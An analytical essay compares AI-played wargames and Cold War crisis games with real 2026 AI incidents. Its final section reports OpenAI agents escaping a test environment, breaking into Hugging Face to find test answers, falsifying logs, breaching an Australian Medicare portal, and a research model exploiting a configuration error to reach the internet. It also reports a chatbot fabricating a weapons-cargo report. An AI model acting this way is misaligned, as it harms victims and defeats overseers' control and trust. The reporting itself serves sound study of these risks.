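If the type of game made no difference, a split in nuclear use this uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 330. Claude's typical highest action, however, was about the same with and without a deadline. The same deadline can therefore be a trigger for one player and make little difference to another.

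A deadline is a trigger set by the designer, stated in the briefing, and it arrives regardless of what the players do. A losing side with 20 turns left can wait for its rival to make a mistake, but on the final turn waiting means certain defeat, so even a desperate action with a small chance of success looks better. (In Intelligence Rising, players had a different reason to attack on the last turn, because their victims could not retaliate.) On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was close to winning and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won outright.

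Time pressure does not fully explain the results. Half the games with deadlines ended more than two turns early. The games with deadlines also had different stories from those without, which were about alliances and changes in the balance of power, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of time. In one briefing with a deadline, models read that the enemy might launch a nuclear strike within hours and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". A model that then used nuclear weapons may have been responding to this advice as much as to the deadline.

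Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of other scenario features, but he thinks the models' consistent behaviour across scenarios points to time pressure. The best support comes from a race for mineral deposits, where the scenario text mentions neither nuclear weapons nor national survival, yet GPT-5.2 reached the level of nuclear use in both of its games. But according to the same text, whoever is ahead on turn 15 gets everything, which could also explain the escalation. Running the minerals game repeatedly with and without the deadline, and with and without the winner-takes-all rule, would be an inexpensive way to separate their effects.

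### Rules that reward escalation or restraint

The scoring in Payne's games also favours escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. Threats to destroy cities count for much less until one side crosses the threshold for nuclear use, after which they count in full. The models could see which side had gained territory after each turn, but not the numerical values.

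This probably helps explain why no model chose any of the eight available concessions. Payne finds the result "somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may make giving in harder to learn than escalating, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that conceding meant losing territory under the rules. But the rules did not fully determine the models' choices, because GPT-5.2 often remained restrained in games without deadlines even when it was losing.

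The 95 per cent figure for nuclear use also depends on Payne's definition of use, which appears to include every action at or above a limited nuclear strike. Two of the actions ranked above a limited strike are threats, in which a country targets cities or prepares a final attack without firing. Payne mentions three cases in which a side made such threats but they did not have their full effect on territory. If those were three separate games in which nobody fired, the rate would fall to 81 per cent.

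That is still much higher than in the randomised game about hacking nuclear command systems, where 9 per cent of human teams used nuclear weapons after an invasion. The two games differ in almost every rule, so we can't attribute the gap to the players alone.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game at George Mason University in November 2025 in which 15 officers from 12 NATO countries faced a Russia played by ChatGPT 4.0. The crisis opens with a scripted event in which Russia anchors a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard under naval escort. The model's instructions included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home.

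Norway then tried to board and inspect the platform, which served as a further trigger. The model responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the United Nations, a ban on exports of Arctic crude oil, staged video footage and secret underwater operations. It never made a nuclear threat. Russia specialists who reviewed the game found this behaviour coherent but more measured than the Kremlin's often is. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty and partly to the model's training. Some participants thought Russia kept up the pressure regardless of what NATO did, which would make Norway's boarding attempt less important than it appears.

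The list of options can also affect how violent the results look. Lamparth and colleagues classify 12 of the 14 options in their second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence and preserving the status quo through deterrence, so almost any active plan includes at least one "aggressive" option. They acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only to compare players, but a reader who sees only the percentages could easily imagine far more violence than the players chose.

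Small changes in wording also affected recommendations. The full briefing included three presidential priorities: protecting American service members, limiting damage to the ships and avoiding escalation. Including them made GPT-3.5 about 17 percentage points more likely to recommend firing at nearby Chinese vessels. The model may have given more weight to protecting service members, which came first on the list.

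The models were more aggressive when they wrote an imaginary discussion before deciding than when they decided immediately. The discussion brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the human teams' level of aggression, but it also made them choose more actions than people did. A researcher could therefore raise or lower escalation by adding or removing the discussion, without changing the crisis.

### A human opponent who can exploit caution

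An earlier George Mason game, played in December 2023, let human opponents exploit a model's restraint. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes two versions of the US National Security Council's deputies committee, one played by people and the other by GPT-4. Both faced a crisis in the Taiwan Strait adapted from a Stanford University scenario. A team of people played China and responded to each committee separately.

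The human committee threatened force, launched cyberattacks, imposed broad sanctions and escorted merchant ships through the strait. GPT-4 concentrated on high-level talks, legal remedies and avoiding confrontation. China backed down against the human committee but attacked the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu against GPT-4, in preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

Jaffer and Jones suggest that GPT-4's caution encouraged the Chinese team to attack. If so, a pattern of restraint triggered the attack rather than a provocation, and an analyst who scored only the American actions would have rated GPT-4's game as the safer one. But this was a single game, and the Chinese team were Americans who were not fully separated from the human committee and its conversations. Late in the game, after China had built up its forces, GPT-4 also signalled that it might escalate, so the attack did not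 follow uninterrupted restraint.

The model also left parts of some questions unanswered, and the organisers did not ask again because they wanted to keep the game realistic. A human deputy who ignored a question about defending an island would probably soon be asked again, so some of the committee's apparent passivity may have come from how people used the model.

### From a model's choice to a leader's

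More runs make an estimate of a model's behaviour more precise, but they do not make the model more like a person. Suppose a model orders a strike in 400 of 1,000 runs. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the model's strike rate under those instructions is probably between 37 and 43 per cent. If real cabinets would strike 15 per cent of the time, another million runs would narrow that range but still overestimate the cabinets' rate by about 25 points.

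To support a claim about leaders, researchers must also show that people and models respond similarly when they play the same game, as Lamparth and colleagues tried to do, and that the people who played resemble leaders in a real crisis. Agreement between models and experts cannot establish the second point.

Payne defends the method without assuming that models are perfect substitutes for people. He wants researchers to calibrate models against known patterns of human reasoning and then use them to explore crises that are too rare or too expensive to study otherwise. He also notes that different models behaved very differently when given the same background briefing, so the Cold War setting alone did not determine the results. History may make leaders look safer than they are, because 80 years without nuclear use in a crisis between great powers is a short record and may owe something to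 luck.

Models can also be useful without predicting anyone's decision, because planners can judge a model's proposals on their merits. GPT-4 proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a campaign against Chinese propaganda, none of which the human committee in Virginia had considered. The committee's members said afterwards that they would probably have considered these ideas, and often adopted them, if a staff member or an AI assistant had suggested them.

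Language models may be most useful for rehearsing a game about stolen model weights before officials play it. Designers could give several models versions of the game with and without a theft, then reword the briefing, remove the deadline and change the list of options. If a theft leads to strikes only under one wording, the effect is probably an artifact of the design. If the effect persists through all these changes, the designers have a good reason to test it with human players, who are in limited supply.

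## Cold War crisis games and what leaders did afterwards

Language models can replay a crisis hundreds of times, but unlike some players of Cold War crisis games, they have never been responsible for decisions in a real war. In 1964 McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, accepted an invitation to a Pentagon game about Vietnam. Ten months after the game, he recommended bombing North Vietnam. Researchers can use records like these to compare what officials did in a game with what they or their colleagues did in office.

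A correct forecast doesn't prove that a wargame influenced a government, though writers on wargames often treat it as proof. The government may have ignored the game, and governments can also change course because of a game whose forecast was wrong.

### Berlin, 1961

East Germany began building the Berlin Wall on 13 August 1961. Within a month, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the White House were playing a crisis game about the city, devised by Thomas Schelling, an economist at RAND. The planners feared that people inside and outside the government would misread the game, so they intended to disguise it as a conference on NATO's long-range planning.

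The archive record *BERLIN CRISIS Game, 1961* (1961) covers two games. One ran from 8 to 11 September, with two teams of about four people, four moves and free adjudication. The other took place at Camp David, the president's country retreat, from 29 September to 1 October. Later accounts tend to treat them as one game.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who co-wrote the study of hacking and nuclear command, describes the game in a Hoover Institution film. The crisis began with a domestic episode and quickly became a nuclear showdown between the United States and the Soviet Union. It ended close to the status quo, after some conventional fighting but no use of nuclear weapons, and both teams thought they had won.

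That last result is probably the most useful. Two governments that can each claim victory will find it easier to stop, but each may also conclude that its pressure worked and push harder next time. One author writing both sides would have known who won, and might never have thought of an ending in which they disagreed.

Schneider also says that players took the lessons of Camp David straight into the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The best-known evidence is a remark by John McNaughton, a Defense Department official, that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". McNaughton was saying that the real crisis felt like the games, not that anyone chose differently because of them. To show influence, a historian would need an official who attributed a decision to a game, or a clear difference between the advice of players and non-players.

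### Vietnam, 1964

The Joint War Games Agency, which ran exercises for the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, held a game called SIGMA I-64 from 6 to 9 April 1964. According to the archive's description of the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Final Report*, three teams of about 15 people, drawn from the government, the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, played two moves under free adjudication. The planning papers filed with the agency's *SIGMA I-64 Memorandum to Planning Group Members* (1964) include an invitation to Bundy and his acceptance.

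The designers wanted to test whether strategies that the United States was already proposing for an escalating war would work. Because escalation was the subject of the game, its occurrence is weak evidence of what would have set off a larger war.

A more senior game, SIGMA II-64, followed in September. Its players included Bundy, McNaughton and General Curtis LeMay, head of the Air Force. H. R. McMaster, an army officer and historian, recounts in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that both games cast doubt on the plan to bomb the North with gradually increasing force. North Vietnam had little industry to lose, and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, needed few supplies from outside. The American side was drawn towards sending ground troops. In October George Ball, the under secretary of state, used the September result in a long memorandum against escalation.

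The real government's responses to attacks over the following months were uneven:

| Date | Event | American deaths | US response against North Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1964 | Two reported attacks on destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never happened | 0 | One round of air strikes |
| 1 November 1964 | Mortar attack on Bien Hoa air base | 4 or 5 | None |
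| 24 December 1964 | Bombing of an officers' hotel in Saigon | 2 | None |
| 7 February 1965 | Attack on American bases at Pleiku | 8 | Air strikes within hours, then a sustained campaign from 2 March |

Deaths alone cannot explain this pattern, since the United States struck after an incident that killed nobody and held back after two that did. The attack on Bien Hoa came two days before a presidential election. By February the election was over, the South Vietnamese government looked close to collapse, and Bundy and others were already pressing for a bombing campaign. Bundy reportedly told a journalist that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would come along if one waited. He was in Vietnam when Pleiku was attacked, and the attack may have affected him more than the remark suggests. Still, this is the clearest case in the record of a trigger that gave leaders an occasion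 for a decision they were already preparing.

That would have been very hard to show in a game. If a control team had injected the Pleiku attack and the American team had ordered air strikes, the note-taker would have written that the attack led to the bombing. The record would have left out the two earlier attacks and the months of argument in between.

### A correct forecast that changed little

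The SIGMA players were right about the bombing. The North kept supplying and fighting the war throughout the sustained campaign, which lasted until November 1968. US Marines landed at Da Nang on 8 March 1965, six days after the campaign began, and about 184,000 American troops were in South Vietnam by the end of the year.

It is harder to say how much credit the games deserve for this. Some intelligence analysts already doubted that bombing would make Hanoi give in, and intelligence officers were among the players. With free adjudication, bombing "failed" in the game because Americans playing Hanoi refused to yield and American umpires judged that they could hold out. A supporter of the bombing could fairly have replied that the result only reflected the doubts of the players and umpires. The sceptics had good reasons, based on North Vietnam's economy and the guerrillas' supply needs, but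 an analyst could have studied both without a game.

The games do not seem to have changed the decision, perhaps because Bundy thought the bombing was worth doing even if it failed. In his memorandum of 7 February, he put the odds of success somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent and argued that even a failed campaign would answer the charge that the United States had not done all it could. McNaughton was blunter in March 1965, attributing 70 per cent of the American aim to avoiding a humiliating defeat and only 10 per cent to a better life for the South Vietnamese.

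A wargame that tests only whether an attack will make the enemy stop therefore leaves out other reasons a leader may have for ordering it. Exercises about a stolen AI model could have the same gap. Players may decide against a cyberattack on the thief if it would achieve nothing, but a president facing an angry Congress might order it anyway.

Timing also limited the later games. The Joint War Games Agency's *SIGMA II-65 Final Report* describes play from 26 to 30 July 1965 by officers from lieutenant colonel to major general and civilians of similar rank. On 28 July, Johnson announced that he was raising American forces in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000. Senior officials later watched and discussed a video summary of the game. They received its conclusions without having to defend a position against an opponent, the part of a game that its supporters value most.

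### Why players held back from nuclear weapons

Most Cold War games have no matching real decision to compare them with. But the games often raised the possibility of nuclear war, and no leader has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

Pauly (2018), in *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?*, studied the records of 26 American political-military games held between 1958 and 1972 to find out why players refrained from using nuclear weapons. *Article Review 120* (Ludvik, 2019) is the best short account of his evidence. The games involved both nuclear and non-nuclear opponents. The players included senior political and military leaders, and they debated their choices at length afterwards. Records of these debates survive because censors removed details of weapons from the declassified files but left the conversations.

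Players typically decided against nuclear use. Pauly sorted the reasons they gave into five kinds:

| Reason for restraint | Meaning | Games in which players gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | The enemy might retaliate | 12 |
| Practicality | Nuclear weapons would not help, or other weapons would do better | 9 |
| Reputation | Other countries would condemn the user | 8 |
| Ethics | It would be wrong | 3 |
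| Precedent | It would make later use easier | 1 |

Players could give several reasons for restraint in one game. Deterrence was the only reason in five games, and practicality was the only one in SIGMA I-64. Reputation, ethics and precedent always appeared alongside another reason, so Ludvik points out that they may not be enough to restrain anyone by themselves.

Concern for America's reputation restrains leaders less reliably than the table implies. In the games it was a reason not to use nuclear weapons, but in McNaughton's memorandum it was a reason to continue a failing war.

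A count of ethical arguments cannot distinguish officials who had no moral objection from those who kept one private. Ludvik takes the small number of these arguments as evidence against a "nuclear taboo", a moral revulsion so strong that leaders do not seriously consider using nuclear weapons. But officials may put a moral objection in practical terms because these carry more weight in a room full of officers. The title of a study of RAND's 1950s games, *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), describes this possibility.

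Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions debatable. For example, players in the 1972 game EPSILON saw no real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting and feared that the conflict would escalate. Pauly coded this as deterrence alone, although the first reason sounds like practicality. Recoding a few such cases could reverse the order of the top two reasons, which are only three games apart.

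Restraint is also weak evidence if the players had no reason to use nuclear weapons. Pauly's appendix describes the first game in the sample, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". If it resembled the Soviet interventions in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, when NATO stayed out, holding back was the obvious choice. DETEX is much better evidence, because the players' refusal to escalate is hard to dismiss as a product of the game's design. Its designers had tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as possible, but the players still could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attack.

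The sample is also incomplete. The agency's 1965 report mentions three or four senior games in a normal year, which would come to about 45 to 60 games over the 15 years Pauly studied. The rate may have been lower at other times, but the games that remain secret could differ from those the government released.

### Who was playing

Undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s were much less cautious than the senior players in Pauly's sample. Researchers still disagree about how much experts and students differ, but the two groups do seem to have differed on nuclear use in this period, and it is reassuring that the senior players were the more cautious.

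Experts also differed among themselves. In the early 1950s, two divisions of RAND, the mathematicians and the social scientists, each built games to study nuclear war. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons and the social scientists were restrained. Both groups were highly educated, worked in the same building and faced the same adversary, the Soviet Union. Because each division designed its own game, the rules may explain the difference as much as the players' outlook. Either way, anyone who saw only one of the games would have badly misjudged how experts act in a nuclear crisis.

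### Proud Prophet, 1983

Proud Prophet, the most famous Cold War game, began on 13 June 1983 and ended in catastrophe. It involved several hundred people from the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency and the State Department. The fullest recent account, by Frank Jones in War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, draws on Paul Bracken, who chronicled the game, and Phillip Karber, who helped create it. Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defence, and General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, secretly made the top American decisions through stand-ins. Schelling directed the control team.

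In this account, the Soviet side used a biological agent against Bonn, and NATO took four days to establish who was responsible. Warsaw Pact forces then attacked and used chemical weapons on NATO's air bases. When they began to break through, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet side responded with similar weapons and the front stabilised, but both sides then used larger weapons. Each side explained its actions over a hotline, but neither believed the other. Strikes on military targets also damaged cities. Weinberger finally ordered an all-out nuclear attack, and the game's death toll reached half a billion.

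The first nuclear use came when defeat was near, as it did among the Chinese teams in the CSIS game about Taiwan. Doctrine is a better explanation for the later steps, which defeat cannot explain because the front had stopped moving. The American side was following NATO's actual strategy, which went from direct defence to deliberate escalation to a general nuclear response, and the Soviet side was following Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. Because both sides were carrying out their plans, the game did not test what frightened leaders would do if they were free to abandon them.

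Jones writes that the Soviet team's refusal to stop after limited nuclear strikes exposed an American misunderstanding of Soviet doctrine. But Americans played the Soviet team, so the game showed that American specialists disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would stop. This was useful to know, but the game did not show which view was right.

### How the story grew

The Pentagon has released only a heavily redacted version of the official report on Proud Prophet, and it omits the findings. Most of the story therefore rests on what participants said or wrote decades later. Jones's outline is plausible, and Karber and Bracken were in a position to know what happened, but outsiders cannot yet check the outline against the official record.

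Popular accounts make much stronger claims. The New York Times' summary of *The Secret Pentagon War Game That Offers a Stark Warning* (Langewiesche, 2024) says the outcome reveals that nuclear escalation "inevitably spirals out of control". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen*, the journalist says the games taught us that "no matter how it begins, it ends in nuclear apocalypse". Milan's *Proud Prophet and how nuclear wars end* reproduces a passage from her book *Nuclear War: A Scenario* (2024), in which Jacobsen claims that every simulated scenario ended the same way, whatever event had started it. She writes that half a billion people die in the opening salvo alone, and almost everyone who survives it starves.

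If Jones is right that Proud Prophet was a single game, it had only one opening and cannot show that the opening made no difference. One run that ends in catastrophe is compatible with a true rate of catastrophe as low as 5 per cent. If there were several scenarios, as Jacobsen writes, they still shared the same war plans and many of the same people. Players in Pauly's 26 games usually stopped short of using nuclear weapons, which is hard to reconcile with any law that crises end in annihilation. A law that applied only after the first use of a nuclear weapon would be easier to defend, although some runs of the CSIS games with nuclear use ended in a settlement.

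The effect on policy is also uncertain. Bracken writes that Weinberger and Vessey rejected several strategic ideas after the game, including early use of nuclear weapons and launching on warning of an attack. Weinberger secretly played in the game, so it is plausible that the experience shook him. Yet NATO kept its strategy of deliberate escalation until 1991. This does not refute Bracken, since leaders can lose faith in a plan without rewriting it, but the official documents do not confirm a change.

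When a game ends in disaster, the more its forecast influences leaders, the harder it is to check. Historians can check the SIGMA forecast because the government went ahead and bombed. If Proud Prophet did lead Weinberger to avoid early nuclear use, nobody can test its forecast in the same way.

### Levine against Schelling

In 1964, the year of the first SIGMA games on bombing, three researchers at RAND argued about crisis games in a series of drafts sent through the internal mail. Robert Levine doubted that games were evidence about real crises. Schelling defended them because they show players possibilities they would not have thought of. William Jones, who had helped run RAND's own games, also took part. According to *Crisis Games and RAND* (2007), Levine felt the issues were still relevant 27 years later and republished the whole exchange as *Crisis games 27 years later* (Levine, Schelling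 and Jones, 1991).

All of them had been involved in crisis games. *Simulation of Decisionmaking in Crises* (Averch and Lavin, 1964), a RAND memorandum of the same year, lists Jones in its acknowledgements among the principals of a series of crisis games and Levine among those who took part or contributed. The memorandum compared the escalation of violence in three gaming experiments with escalation in real crises. Given Levine's doubts, this kind of check is needed, but the AI exercises still largely lack it.

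Levine has the better case on forecasting. The SIGMA games were right about bombing, but for reasons from outside the game, and the RAND divisions reached opposite results on nuclear war. A planner in 1955 or 1964 could not tell from the play alone which game to believe. Levine's doubts apply less well to Pauly's evidence, which is the arguments that officials made. Those arguments are evidence of what officials found persuasive in front of their colleagues, even if the crisis that prompted them was unrealistic.

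Schelling argues that nobody can list the things that would never occur to them. An analyst who plans both sides of a crisis therefore cannot be surprised by the other side, while two teams with secret intentions can surprise each other. In the Berlin game, the teams reached an ending that each regarded as its own victory. If Bracken is right, Weinberger learned something similar from a Soviet team that did not stop when expected.

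But a player who sees a possibility in a game may not act on it. Bundy took part in games in which bombing failed and acknowledged in writing that it might fail, but he still recommended it. Schelling could answer that he never promised better decisions, only a wider view of what might happen. That is fair, but many sponsors pay for games on the stronger claim that they improve decisions.

His argument also depends on where the surprise comes from. When an opposing team does something unexpected, the players learn how others may interpret their actions, which is hard to learn alone. When the control team introduces the surprise, as with the Chinese AGI programme in RAND's Two Moonshots, the players learn only what the designers had already thought of.

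## The AI incidents of 2026 set against the exercises

Levine and Schelling could compare crisis games with the real crises over Berlin and Cuba, but people who ran exercises about advanced AI had very few real events to compare them with until 2026. That year, OpenAI's agents broke into an American company and an Australian government website, two American laboratories claimed that AI was doing a substantial part of their research, and the US government accused Chinese firms of copying American models on a large scale.

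Nobody injected these events or wrote them into a story, and the people responding were real ministers and executives with their jobs at stake. But each event was much smaller than its counterpart in the exercises:

| Event in an exercise | Nearest event of 2026 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained attack by AI agents (Robot Insurgency) | Break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian Medicare portal | Nobody died, and the agents came from an American company's own tests |
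| Company claims AGI and asks for state support (Two Moonshots) | Claims by OpenAI and Anthropic about automated research | Neither company claimed AGI |
| China steals a leading model's weights (AI 2027) | Chinese firms accused of training on American models' answers | The accusation concerns outputs, not weights |

### Ten days to identify the attacker

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, was the first public account of the attack on the company. It described a break-in over the previous weekend by an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agents used, and it accused nobody. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said the agent's sophistication had made the company suspect a leading AI laboratory, according to Головне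 в Україні's *ШІ-агент OpenAI вийшов з-під контролю та здійснив кібератаку на Hugging Face*, a Ukrainian news report that cites Reuters.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) confirmed the suspicion, acknowledging that its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well they could attack computer systems, with some of their usual restrictions switched off. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters count of nearly 700 agents, which also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

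Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The company says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally. Reuters' sources, in The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, say OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement, when staff found clues in internal records on 18 and 19 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, cites a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, which said that its staff asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and only then understood whose attack it was. These accounts could all be true if OpenAI noticed the odd behaviour first and connected it to the attack on Hugging Face later.

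In Robot Insurgency, the government identifies the attacker about a week after the attack. That is close to the real case, in which the public learned who was responsible ten days after the break-in began, when the company responsible disclosed it. A government that had ordered the attack would have kept quiet, and investigators might then have needed months, so the real case is a poor guide to how long a president would wait to learn who was behind a hostile attack.

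Some experts also objected to calling the agents "rogue". In The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), the social scientist Hannes Cools pointed out that people decided to switch off the safeguards and that the models were following instructions to attack. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, was more struck by the agents' apparently independent choice of target. Both points are right, and a foreign government hit by such an attack would probably care about both. It could hold OpenAI responsible for the test without believing that anyone at OpenAI had chosen the victim.

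### Pressure on OpenAI

The first official reaction in Washington was mild. Revell (2026), in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*, reported on 23 July that the White House was monitoring the incident. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, called for compulsory incident reporting and external safety testing. Delangue travelled to San Francisco to meet OpenAI's executives. According to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, he asked for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million of computing resources to strengthen Hugging Face users' defences. On 10 September, Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reported that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless".

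The closest match in the exercises is the leaked memo in AI 2027, after which Congress subpoenas the company. In both cases, an American company lost control of its AI and American politicians turned against the company. The leak in AI 2027 also leads foreign governments to demand a pause, because the AI in the story is far more capable than the real one and they fear for their safety.

OpenAI voluntarily stopped training its most capable models in September, after one of its research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after OpenAI had blocked internet access and used teams of agents to look for ways out. Later that month, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, said a pilot review had found several new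 vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its final system over imminent safety concerns. OpenAI's real pause suggests that the players, or the rules, made companies look more reckless than they are. The pause is weak evidence, though, because it lasted less than a month and OpenAI was giving up some training time, while the teams in the game were deciding whether to give up the win.

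### An account that kept changing

Players in an exercise can trust the briefing because the facilitator knows what happened, but the public account of the Hugging Face break-in kept changing for two months afterward. On 28 July, OpenAI said it had found no other activity of similar severity or scale. On 26 August, it disclosed in a technical report that it had missed several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In mid-September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) carried a Reuters report that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May.

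The outside review could not have caught this. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood published 91 pages on the incident, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period was sensible for studying how the agents organised the attack, but too narrow to show how long they had been interested in the target.

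The later discoveries did not contradict OpenAI's basic account of an accident. But if the victim had been a Chinese ministry, an apology in July followed by news in September of earlier break-ins would have made that account look very much like a cover story. RAND's exercise is realistic in having players reassess their first response after a second briefing, and it would be more realistic if some of that briefing were wrong.

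### Three months to reach a prime minister

The Australian case began earlier but came to light later. An OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November.

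| Step | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agents break in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June, Australian time |
| OpenAI identifies its agents as responsible | About 18 to 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI contacts the victim | About 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learns that OpenAI was responsible | 21 July | 24 September |

OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only because the Hugging Face attack had led it to review its agents' past activity. It notified Australia four weeks later by emailing an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened the email almost 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email and three months after the break-in.

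RAND's European players, faced with criminals using an AI model, spent their time debating whether they had a national crisis or a routine technical problem. In Australia, nobody seems to have debated this at first. The agency handled the email as a software fault. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, similarly explains the company's choice of inbox in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, saying that staff saw "a technical situation" and looked for technical people to contact.

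Officials acted faster when they thought the Medicare breach might become public. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff noticed that OpenAI was disclosing other incidents overseas and asked whether this one would be next. The agency's security chief said he would ask OpenAI to promise not to disclose the breach unless both sides agreed. A day later, the minister's office suggested telling Australia's AI Safety Institute, "as we will get asked when they were advised".

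Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. He called it "obviously unacceptable" and set up a taskforce and a forensic investigation, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and described the agent's contact with three other Australian sites as entirely normal. The documents released in November mention a failed attempt to get non-public data from one of the three.

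Kwon apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that he promised immediate notice of any further breach and supported compulsory reporting. OpenAI had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare break-in without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

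That admission matters for the exercises because an attack cannot trigger a crisis if nobody notices it. The attack in Robot Insurgency is obvious because it kills 26 people. The Medicare agent did something far milder, and its victim noticed nothing for almost three months. The companies that own the agents partly determine which incidents leaders hear about, much as a control team decides when a player discovers a theft.

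Neither case gives much reason to doubt that a large attack could end in force. People who expect a president to mobilise after a mass killing by unknown robots and people who expect restraint would both have predicted inquiries and apologies after a break-in that exposed health statistics. The attacker's identity also made a mild response predictable, since Australia was dealing with a company from an allied country that it wants to attract investment from, and the company wrote to admit responsibility. The incidents are much better evidence about the early hours of a crisis, when someone has to notice the attack, work out who is behind it and find the right person to call.

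### A cargo that did not exist

The incident that came closest to a clash between states involved a false report and no attack. CNN revealed it on 18 September, and *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, retells it. In the spring, during the US-Iran conflict, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft took off and special forces assembled to board the ship. At the last moment, a senior analyst reread the report, found no basis for it and stopped the operation.

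CNN relied on four sources. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the matter, so the account calls for some caution. If it is right, it is better evidence than the agent attacks for one inference from RAND's exercises, that a change in what officials believe can set forces moving even when the other side has done nothing new. In CNN's account, an AI system produced the false belief.

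None of the AI exercises described so far includes this kind of event. Their designers imagine AI as the prize, the weapon or the attacker, and give players briefings written by people. A designer could easily add an incorrect AI-written report to one team's briefing and see whether anyone checks it. Counting how many teams order the boarding would be more useful than running the exercise again with everyone knowing the cargo is real.

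### Claims about automated research

On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Its post *Research acceleration* defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Later that month Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

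Both claims are automation milestones, but neither government appears to have responded with a threat or a military step. That fits AI 2027, in which officials dismiss the early gains as the equivalent of good assistants and grow alarmed only later. It also fits the view that such claims never cause a crisis. An AI comparable to an intern who needs supervision is far less capable than the AGI that the company in Two Moonshots claims to have built, so the lack of a crisis in September 2026 does not show which view is right.

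The release of a powerful model had a clearer effect on governments than either claim. In the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), officials say that shared alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, led to quiet discussions about an emergency channel before President Trump's visit to China in May. His administration had previously shown little interest in such talks. Under President Biden, American diplomats had raised runaway AI with Chinese officials in Switzerland in 2024, but the Chinese side treated the danger as theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Later that year, the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

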